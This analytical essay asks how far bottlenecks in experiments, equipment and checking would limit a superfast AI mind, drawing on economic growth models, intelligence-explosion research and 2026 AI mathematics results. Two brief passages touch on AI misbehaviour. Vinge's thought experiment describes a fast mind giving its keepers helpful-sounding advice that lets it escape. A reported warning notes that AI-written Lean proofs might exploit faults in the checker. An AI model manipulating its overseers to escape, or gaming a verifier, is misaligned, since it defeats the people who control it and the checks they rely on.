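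He also expects discovery to speed up significantly. In 2008 he wrote that it would "hopefully" do so, and by 2017 he had changed this to "certainly". This is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that thinking may be only a small part of science. If thinking were a fifth of the work, then by Amdahl's law even infinitely fast thought would make science only 1.25 times as fast. For a much larger gain, thought would have to shorten the other four-fifths as well. Kelly describes how it could, since he expects AI to ask questions no human would ask and simulations to identify the experiments most worth doing. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same. The two sides therefore disagree about how much of the waiting a fast mind could avoid, and neither has measured it.

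Littman's answers also depend on the length of time. He raised his estimate from essentially zero for a few days to 1% for anything under five years, because five years "is enough for some experimentation". The question was about an AI running at human speed, so the 1% is not an estimate for a superfast mind. Reed does not think superintelligence is impossible, and says the world will almost certainly not look remotely normal in 50 years.

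If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slow the remaining steps will be, a transformation within a few years is very unlikely. Their evidence is mostly historical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting debate, notes that electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. It also notes that those who expect faster change reply that highly capable systems might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems of their own deployment. Electric motors could do none of this, so we cannot tell from the historical record whether a superfast mind could.

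Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves repeatedly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, points out that they also exclude "superintelligent" AI from their account of how people and machines will divide the work, because they find the usual idea of it incoherent. That objection does not obviously apply to a mind that thinks like a human but a thousand times faster, which is easier to define.

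Diffusion also matters less to some projects than to others. Raising productivity across a country requires millions of people to change how they work. Slow adoption by law firms and hospitals would not delay the mind in Yudkowsky's protein example, but that mind would still have to wait for its experiments.

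## The view that progress would be fast but paced by its slowest steps

Some writers accept that making and testing things takes time, and try to estimate how much. They mostly expect progress about ten times as fast as today's. That is far slower than Yudkowsky's week-long route to nanotechnology, but far faster than the decades-long process that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives the best-known version of this view. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and has worked in biology and neuroscience. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. It has no body, but it can order materials, direct experiments and control existing laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".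 The speedup is modest, but the AI also benefits from the number of copies and the quality of their thinking.

He finds it implausible that such an AI would transform the world in seconds or days, and equally implausible that it would add very little.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from a little more labour or land, with everything else unchanged, its marginal return. Amodei proposes asking the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a world with plenty of intelligence would likewise run short of something else. He lists five things that might limit it:

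- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, hardware and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a very powerful AI could forecast the motion of three bodies orbiting one another only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
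- Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do, and a well-behaved AI would respect many of these restrictions.
- Physical laws set absolute limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and computing takes a minimum amount of energy for each bit erased.

Much of this list overlaps with Kelly's argument, but Amodei differs from him in expecting most of these limits to loosen over time. An AI might develop a test on cells in a dish that replaces an experiment on live animals, or help to build a bigger particle accelerator. It might also find legitimate ways to speed up slow procedures. He thinks intelligence would be "heavily bottlenecked" at first, but that AI would gradually find ways around most of the limits without ever removing them completely.

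### Decades of biology in five to ten years

Amodei guesses powerful AI would bring the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years. He reckons about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are ways of measuring or altering living things, such as new kinds of microscope, cheap genome sequencing and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

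His first reason is that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. His second is that some discoveries came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. His third is that most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

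The CRISPR delay is consistent with Amodei's account but doesn't prove it, because laboratory tools improved a great deal during those 25 years, so researchers had better tools as well as more time to think. His tenfold figure also depends on his assumption that most other progress follows from the major discoveries. If major discoveries supplied half of all progress and came ten times as often, while the other half continued at its old pace, biology as a whole would move 5.5 times as fast.

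He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would require progress at least 100 times as fast as today's, but he doubts that one year is long enough, because experiments and hardware design need a minimum number of rounds and each round takes a minimum time. Suppose a line of research needs six successive animal experiments of four months each. It would take two years however many AIs worked on it. Over ten years, though, the AIs could pursue thousands of such lines in parallel.

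Ageing is a hard case for Amodei, as it was for Kelly, because the results take decades to appear. He suggests that researchers may need reliable, measurable early signs of ageing so that they could compare treatments without waiting for people to grow old. He also thinks copying a human brain into software would probably take longer than 5 to 10 years, even with powerful AI. If so, brain emulations would not be among the first superfast minds.

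Some critics think Amodei underrates superintelligence. He expects AI to help build more capable AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine because other factors will increasingly limit what extra intelligence can do. The critics reply that he seems to picture an AI two or three times as clever as the cleverest human, rather than a hundred times. They doubt that anyone can be confident that a mind a hundred times as clever would fail to speed up or avoid the bottlenecks on his list.

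The criticism is partly fair, but Amodei already expects AI to overcome many of those bottlenecks. He and his critics disagree about how long this would take, which neither side has measured, and about the quality of thought. More speed would make little difference to his estimate, because at 100 times human speed the experiments would already take up most of the time.

In a later interview, Amodei said that AI had improved about as fast as he had expected, give or take a year or two. This bears on when powerful AI might arrive, but it doesn't show how fast biology would progress afterwards.

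### A century of progress in a decade

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, reaches a similar figure from a model of economic growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how long AI would take to produce the technology that people would otherwise develop over the next hundred years. They write "just a few years" in their summary, but they argue in detail for less than a decade.

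MacAskill and Moorhouse first estimate how fast research effort could grow. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Each year, AI companies can run a model of a given ability about ten times as efficiently, and they have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run it on, so the number of AI workers they could run grows about 25-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse then suppose that AI research effort catches up with human effort. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing at that point and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold each year, which makes it about ten million times larger after a decade.

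The next step is to work out how much technology this effort would produce. Their formula is

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because people working in parallel often duplicate each other's work, and β at 2.4, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. For technology to improve ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty. Over a decade this comes to about 600 times as much research effort, far less than the ten millionfold increase in the conservative scenario.

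So far, thinking has been the model's only input. To allow for equipment and physical labour, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thought a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. If physical inputs don't grow, the required increase in thought rises from 600-fold to about 7,000-fold. They assume 10,000-fold to be cautious.

They also argue that slow fields need not hold back the rest. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly even if particle physics made no progress. In fields that depend on experiments, AIs could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most useful ones, while people moved into laboratory work to run more of them. Drug development and particle physics would probably speed up less. They admit that averaging progress across fields does not give its effect on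 the economy, because a field that becomes very productive may shrink as a share of the economy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a less favourable case, in which AI researchers do the most easily divided work first, so each added researcher helps less than the one before. Ten million times as much effort then makes technology improve only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for discoveries getting harder. They concede that a century of progress in a decade is then no longer a clear conclusion.

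Their choice of formula for combining thought with physical inputs matters even more. Under their formula, enough thought can make up for any shortage of equipment. Under another common formula, with the same weight of 0.3 on physical inputs, even unlimited thought would multiply research effort by only 3.3.

### How easily thought can replace equipment

Both are versions of a single production function, which is an equation for how much output a set of inputs yields. It has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If thought becomes 1% cheaper relative to equipment, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more thought for each unit of equipment. The function is

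Y = [a × P^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output, P is physical inputs, C is thought and a is the weight on physical inputs. If we measure each quantity relative to its present level, they all start at 1. For a company that minimises its costs, a is then the share of its present spending that goes on physical inputs.

When σ = 1/2, the exponents all become −1, and the function simplifies to

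Y = 1 / (a/P + (1 − a)/C)

If physical inputs stay fixed at P = 1 and a fast mind supplies s times as much thought, then C = s and Y = 1 / (a + (1 − a)/s), which is Amdahl's law with a in place of 1 − p. As s grows, (1 − a)/s shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1/a. Unlimited thought can therefore at most double output when a = 0.5, and raise it at most tenfold when a = 0.1.

For any elasticity σ below 1, output has a ceiling equal to a^(−σ/(1−σ)). When σ reaches 1, the ceiling disappears and the function becomes Y = P^a × C^(1−a), the form MacAskill and Moorhouse use. Output then keeps growing as long as thought does, although each doubling of thought less than doubles output. The table lists the ceiling for several elasticities and the gain from a thousand times as much thought.

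| Elasticity σ | Ceiling, a = 0.5 | Gain at s = 1,000, a = 0.5 | Ceiling, a = 0.1 | Gain at s = 1,000, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 8.3 | 10,000 | 219 |
| 1 | none | 32 | none | 501 |
| 2 | none | 266 | none | 816 |

The ceiling can be too high to matter. At σ = 0.8 and a = 0.1, for example, it is 10,000, far above what a mind with s = 1,000 would reach. The views in this dispute correspond roughly to different rows of the table. Kelly insists that thought cannot replace experiments, which suggests a low elasticity, while the hope that a fast mind could avoid most experiments by thinking suggests an elasticity near or above 1.

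### Weak links

The function treats everything physical as a single input. The economist Charles Jones and his co-authors instead divide work into many tasks, and call the tasks that hold back all the others "weak links". If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, output depends mainly on whatever is scarcest, even when machines do everything else almost for free. Jones and Christopher Tonetti concluded in 2026 that, because of weak links, economic growth would accelerate only slowly as AI automated more work.

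Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies very similar mathematics to AI research. Humans can do every research task in his model, but AI can do only a share of them, α. If AI labour were unlimited, the most research that L human researchers could support would be

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 1/2, automating half the tasks raises this limit to 4 times what the humans could do alone, and automating 90% raises it to 100 times. The limits in the simpler function were lower, at 2 and 10 times, because there the human researchers could not move from the automated tasks to the rest. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61, which gives limits of about 6 and 370 times.

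The ceiling therefore rises as AI learns to do more. Tadepalli asks whether it could rise fast enough for a software intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating without adding computers or human researchers. He finds that the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of research it gets from each unit of computing power must both grow quickly. Greater efficiency alone isn't enough, because the tasks that still need humans would limit progress. As AI takes over those tasks, the same computing power has to cover more work, so efficiency must improve too.

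An explosion requires each kind of improvement to pass a threshold of 1, where doubling research effort yields a further doubling. Using recent trends, Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the share of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. That figure mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving, since published estimates differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency improvement, but it occurs in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

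Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers. He leaves out the computing power they would need to run experiments and train new models, which may be the scarcer resource.

### Measurements from AI companies

Economists have tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, the main physical input to AI research. Companies' hiring and spending give some evidence of how readily they exchange one for the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to compare computing power per employee with wages and the price of computing.

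They got two incompatible answers. In their first model, which counts computing power directly, the elasticity is 2.58, so thought can easily replace computing power. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of research costs, as one would expect if the two were good substitutes.

The second model counts the experiments a company can run at nearly the scale of its largest models. As the models grew, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, but companies kept paying for experiments instead of relying more on researchers. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thought achieves nothing without extra experiments.

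The first estimate has a range of about 1.3 to 3.9, and the second has a range from below zero to about 0.7. These ranges extend two standard errors either side of each estimate, using the larger of the errors that Whitfill and Wu report. They fall on opposite sides of 1, so whether the estimates imply a ceiling depends on the model. Whitfill and Wu don't know which model is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer.

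The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the staff counts don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was a third of training computing at every company in every year.

### Whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration

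*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that does not require knowing σ. The paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the two earlier estimates inconclusive. It also cites a finding that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. This is hard to reconcile with research using a third as much computing as training, although the categories may differ. An error in that ratio would affect the earlier calculation only if the ratio changed from year to year, because a constant error would cancel out.

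Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computers. In their model this requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

1. how much algorithms improve when research effort increases;
2. how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They put the first at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI systems. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

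Their evidence suggests the actual gain is smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point.

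An average can hide a recent rise, though. If the first eight points had made engineers 1.2 times as productive and the next eight had raised them to four times their original productivity, the later points would have been worth 16% each, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is increasing. They conclude that AI research probably does not yet sustain its own acceleration, but they don't rule it out in the near future.

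Any acceleration might also be brief. In one example, an AI system depends on two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If the total computing power needed is the sum of what each process uses, overall efficiency follows Amdahl's law, and the process that AI cannot improve soon limits the gain. Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they are very useful, in which case progress would have to wait for more chips. AI companies can buy more chips with the money they earn from better AI, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this wider economic loop to work more slowly.

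They also distinguish AI that is good at improving algorithms from AI that is good at other valuable work. The first could accelerate while the second lagged, particularly where results are hard to check. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of how far thought could replace equipment in biology or manufacturing, where the physical inputs are cells, animals and machines.

### Ceilings that move

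The philosopher David Thorstad uses bottlenecks to argue against an intelligence explosion. Improving an AI involves many steps, and if one essential step cannot go much faster, it will eventually limit the speed of the whole process. The argument does not depend on knowing in advance which step it will be.

The usual reply is that the slow part of a job need not stay fixed, which is also how Yudkowsky and Soares answer Amdahl's law. Both a and σ describe how researchers work with their current equipment. If a new technique cut the weight on physical inputs from 0.5 to 0.1, the ceiling at σ = 1/2 would rise from 2 to 10 without the mind thinking any faster. Amodei's example of replacing animal experiments with tests on cells is such a change.

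The reply is correct, but developing each new method also takes experiments and equipment. Suppose a starts at 0.5 and each new method halves it, which doubles the ceiling. After ten new methods, the ceiling has risen from 2 to about 2,000. If each method takes a year to develop and test, this takes ten years. If the first takes a year and each method halves the time needed for the next, all ten take less than two years. Yudkowsky's argument for rapid infrastructure needs something like the second case, while Amodei's minimum number of rounds, each with a minimum length, would keep the mind closer to the first.

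## Whether more time to think is enough

In its argument, the Singularity Institute assumed that humans with hundreds of years to think could probably overcome the slowness of their technology. This could mean that one person, or a closed group, could do it by thinking for centuries about what they already knew. It could also mean that a civilisation could do it over a few centuries of ordinary life, in which people also build instruments, run trials and learn from failures.

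Between 1700 and 1910, people developed vaccines, electric motors and aircraft, but they were experimenting the whole time. A mind held back by slow surroundings is more like a person thinking alone, because the faster it thinks, the fewer experiments it can finish in each subjective year. In three hundred subjective years, a mind with s = 1,000 could run about a hundred day-long experiments in sequence, while a mind with s = 1,000,000 could not finish one.

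Evidence about what thought alone can achieve has to come from partial cases, such as inventions that people could have made earlier and fields like mathematics where thinking is nearly all the work.

### Speed and quality

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) calls a human-level mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity". Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought such a mind could be dangerous. He imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the keepers. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, he says, the prisoner could come up with helpful-sounding advice that led to an escape. Three of those years would last about a minute and a half for the keepers.

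Vernor Vinge doubted that speed could take the place of a better mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. He expected "strong superhumanity", which is more than a faster human mind, to differ from us profoundly.

Vinge's dog example is persuasive partly because dogs cannot write anything down. A person can record a result and build on it years later, so human thinking accumulates in a way that a dog's does not. If this ability matters most, a fast human mind already has it, but a fast human might be as stuck as the dog if there are further abilities that humans lack. We cannot tell from the example which is true.

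He adds that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. Bostrom likewise expects that a fast mind could eventually produce a better one. In the terms of *Superintelligence 5*, the two minds differ in direct reach (what a mind can do itself) but not in indirect reach (which includes what it could do by first creating a different kind of mind). The fast mind would still have to discover how to build the better one, which might itself require experiments.

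The institute's premise requires only that humans could come up with the ideas for the first faster tools. Whether more thinking would produce those ideas depends on what has delayed invention in the past.

### Inventions that came late, and theories that stalled

Some inventions appeared long after people had the materials for them. The Montgolfier brothers launched a hot-air balloon of cloth and paper in 1783, though cloth, paper and fire had been available for well over a thousand years. Italian craftsmen were making spectacles by about 1290, but the first known telescopes date from 1608. By the first century BC, Greek craftsmen had built the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze calculator that used at least thirty gears to show the positions of the Sun and Moon. Nothing of similar complexity survives from the next thousand years.

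These delays suggest that a mind might find many inventions just by thinking about existing materials, but more than ideas was missing. Early spectacle lenses were often uneven, and the strong concave lenses used in the first telescopes became common only in the fifteenth century. People melted down old bronze, so other machines like the Antikythera mechanism may have existed and been lost. The balloon is the best of the three examples, but the Chinese had long flown small paper lanterns on hot air, and the Montgolfiers tested models before they built anything large.

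The history of theories about matter and disease, however, suggests that more time to think is not enough. Greek philosophers proposed atoms in the fifth century BC, but argument alone never settled whether atoms existed. The physicist Jean Perrin convinced most of the remaining doubters around 1908 by measuring how tiny particles jiggle in water. Physicians spent some two thousand years attributing illness to an imbalance of bodily fluids. In 1546 Girolamo Fracastoro proposed that invisible seeds carried disease from one person to another, but had no microscope to look for them.

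More thought might have helped people understand disease sooner. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria in the 1670s, but germ theory was not generally accepted for another two centuries. In that time, doctors could have designed much better experiments with the equipment they had, though they would still have had to carry them out.

A superfast mind would therefore gain most where the missing part was an idea that people could test quickly and cheaply, as with the balloon, and least where existing observations fitted several theories equally well. We can't tell from history how common each situation is today, because we can recognise an invention as late only after somebody has made it.

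### A year in a closed room

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks what people would do with a large amount of private time. The chamber comes from the Japanese cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people enter it and live through a year while one day passes outside, a 365-fold speedup. They cannot leave, send messages or receive supplies until the year is over.

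Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for a room in which a year passes for each day outside. A researcher could not bring a whole laboratory or library, and might lose most of the year because they lacked one email or spare part. People who work without outside criticism pursue dead ends, make small mistakes that ruin their work and reinvent what others already know. A group would help, but its members could all make the same mistake. The occupants also age, so someone who earned several doctorates in twelve calendar days would come out twelve years older.

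The chamber would be most valuable in a race. A hedge fund could send in its analysts for a year of research and act on the results the next day, and a software company could fix a year's worth of bugs overnight. Gwern notes that the company would still have to test the new code in the real world and deliver it to customers, so Amdahl's law would limit the gain.

An emulated brain would avoid many of these problems, for four reasons:

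- It could communicate with the outside world throughout, although replies would seem slow. While it waited it could switch to another task, or slow itself down.
- It would use the world's existing power stations and factories, and would not have to carry a year's supplies.
- Its operators could modify it in ways that are impossible with a person.
- It would not age, so it could afford to earn twelve doctorates.

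Gwern suggests that people who see little value in a fast mind may be picturing someone shut in the chamber. That is a fair criticism of those who do. But even with internet access, a mind at s = 365 would experience a wait of about six minutes for a web page that loads in one second, and communication becomes less useful as the speedup grows.

By switching tasks while experiments run, a fast mind could achieve far more in total. Suppose a mind with s = 1,000 needs one subjective day to plan each week-long experiment. The planning takes 86 seconds of calendar time, so the mind could keep 7,000 projects going at once and never be idle. Each project would still advance by one experiment a week, so the mind would not get its first faster tools any sooner unless the 7,000 projects were different attempts at the same goal.

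The chamber would be better than a fast mind in one respect, because everything inside it speeds up, including cheese, laboratory animals and tests of how materials age. Gwern calculates that its users could discover in about 28 years whether a disk stays readable for 10,000 years. A superfast mind speeds up only its own thoughts, so it could not speed up experiments on ageing in primates, which are the chamber's most useful scientific application.

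### What each extra hour is worth

The effect of thinking time is easier to isolate in chess, because the player already knows the rules and needs no experiments. A common rule of thumb in computer chess is that doubling a program's thinking time adds roughly 60 points to its rating, though strong programs gain less. A 60-point lead gives an expected score of about 59% against an otherwise equal opponent.

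If every doubling were worth the same, the total gain would grow with the logarithm of the speedup:

gain in rating ≈ 60 × log₂(s)

A thousandfold speedup is about ten doublings, so it would add 600 points and raise the expected score to 97%. A millionfold speedup is about twenty doublings and would add 1,200 points. The second thousandfold increase would add the same number of points as the first, but would take a thousand times as much computing. If research worked the same way, a mind that spent a million years on a problem would do better than one that spent a thousand, but not nearly a thousand times better.

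Adding scientists may also bring less than a proportional gain. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter said he had used four lists of significant advances to measure scientific output from 1800 to 2000. He found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, about as much as the number of scientists rose. He blamed the way science is organised, arguing that a field can notice and absorb only so many discoveries. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said his experiments had quickly become much harder as researchers finished the simple ones.

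If organisation is the problem, a single fast mind that remembers all its own results would avoid much of it, but if the easy discoveries have gone, the mind would face the same increasing difficulty as everyone else. The count itself is doubtful, because any list of the most important advances can include only so many from each period, however much scientists achieve.

Long thought can also fail because errors accumulate. If each step in an argument has a 99.9% chance of being right, an argument of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no mistake. At 10,000 steps, the chance is about one in 22,000. If checking catches nine mistakes in ten, that chance rises back to 37%. But Gwern points out that people are worse at finding faults in their own ideas than in other people's, and copies of one mind might all overlook the same fault. A mind that reasons for centuries without outside correction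 therefore needs a very reliable way to check itself.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has such a check. With a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can verify every step of a proof without waiting for cells to grow or a courier to arrive. The delay D in the formula calendar time = T/s + D is therefore close to zero, which makes mathematics nearly the ideal case for a fast mind.

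In 2026 AI systems began to solve open problems in mathematics in large numbers. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, so the true success rate may be higher.

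These results took a modest amount of thought. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing power used for the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most thorough commercial service. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly to between 1 and 20 million tokens. A person thinking at the pace of ordinary speech, about 200 tokens a minute, would need between two working weeks and ten working months to produce that many. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples and most of the others were general proofs, so they did not come mainly from searching through examples.

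More effort sometimes solved more problems. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set of 68 open problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two within a fixed budget in September 2026, and reportedly five across all attempts. OpenAI's solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, took about 88 hours, plus 17 for formalisation and checking, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI had earlier used swarms of 10,000 agents. If that many had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of thinking. But most of the problems in Epoch's set remained open, as did thousands of problems in OpenAI's set.

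### How much of it is right

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one also undermined the other two, which relied on it. It revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

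A Lean proof also has to prove the right statement. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London warned on 12 November that, for many of OpenAI's results, nobody had yet checked whether the code proves the theorem as stated or whether it exploits a fault in Lean. Some results also depend on others in the same release. The proof that no method can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

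The Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, went through a much stricter check. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had developed with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Understanding the proof will take longer. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge says he does not yet follow all the arguments himself.

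Outside checking also mattered for the competing human proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. One mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. A superfast mind could check its own arguments at similar speed if it could state them precisely enough for a computer.

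### More thought or better thought

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose the directions, while Claude proposed and developed arguments and did more as the work went on. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 167 years and together had put in far more than a few hundred years of thought, so a lack of ordinary human thinking time was probably not the only obstacle. The proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which few people could know in full, so Claude's breadth of knowledge may have mattered as much as its speed.

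The British mathematician Marcus du Sautoy had a similar experience on a smaller scale. He says AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article. He thought he would probably have died without knowing the answer otherwise. Another 40 years might have been enough, but his failure to settle it in the first 40 suggests that time alone may not solve such problems.

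A proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is better evidence for the value of more thought. OpenAI's model proved that the theory is mathematically sound, and five physicists whom the company asked to assess the proof accepted it on 10 November. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem and believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

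If Witten is right, the model did hard work that humans could have done, along a route that a human had already found. He thinks the second half of the problem, on the masses of the particles, is still "pretty far off" because nobody has left a comparable route. A superfast human-level mind might therefore be very good at completing promising but laborious research programmes. Building the first rapid infrastructure could be such a programme, or it could need an idea that nobody has had.

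Forecasters badly underestimated what AI would do in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It also raises the possibility that this kind of ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. The mathematical results show that large amounts of machine thought can achieve a great deal when the machine can check its own work, but they provide little evidence about fields where only an experiment can check it.

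Programming falls between the two. Jarred Sumner's AI-assisted port of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, took 11 days in 2026. If the same work would have taken a team a year, that is about 33 times as fast, not counting the time people took to adopt it. A port is a favourable case, because the old program shows what the new one should do, and a computer can compare the two without waiting for anyone. Programmers designing something new often have to test it with users to find out whether they have built the right thing.

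## How far thought can replace experiments

Yudkowsky made his boldest claim about how little data a good reasoner needs in *That Alien Message*, his story about fast minds in a slow world. He wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, and that one frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass. He added that general relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" at that point, because Newton's theory might still look more likely.

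People can think of a theory before they have the evidence to single it out. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry behind general relativity some sixty years before Einstein used it. A mind with enough time could write down many possible laws of nature without observing anything, but it would have to find out which was true before it could build something that relied on one of them.

### What a falling apple can show

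In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal agrees that a powerful mind could learn a lot from a few frames, including that there are objects, that they move in three dimensions and that the apple is accelerating. But many laws would fit what it saw. The camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as massive as anything in the picture, so a mind that preferred simple explanations would have little reason to choose it.

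Two apples falling side by side would look like evidence against Newton's law of gravity, because they don't visibly move towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction to each other moves each of them only about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds, far less than a light breeze would.

The three frames do not help much either. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third. Under Newton's law, gravity gets very slightly stronger as the apple nears the Earth, so the apple falls a little further than it would under a constant force. Over two centimetres the difference is about a quarter of the width of a hydrogen atom, which no webcam could detect.

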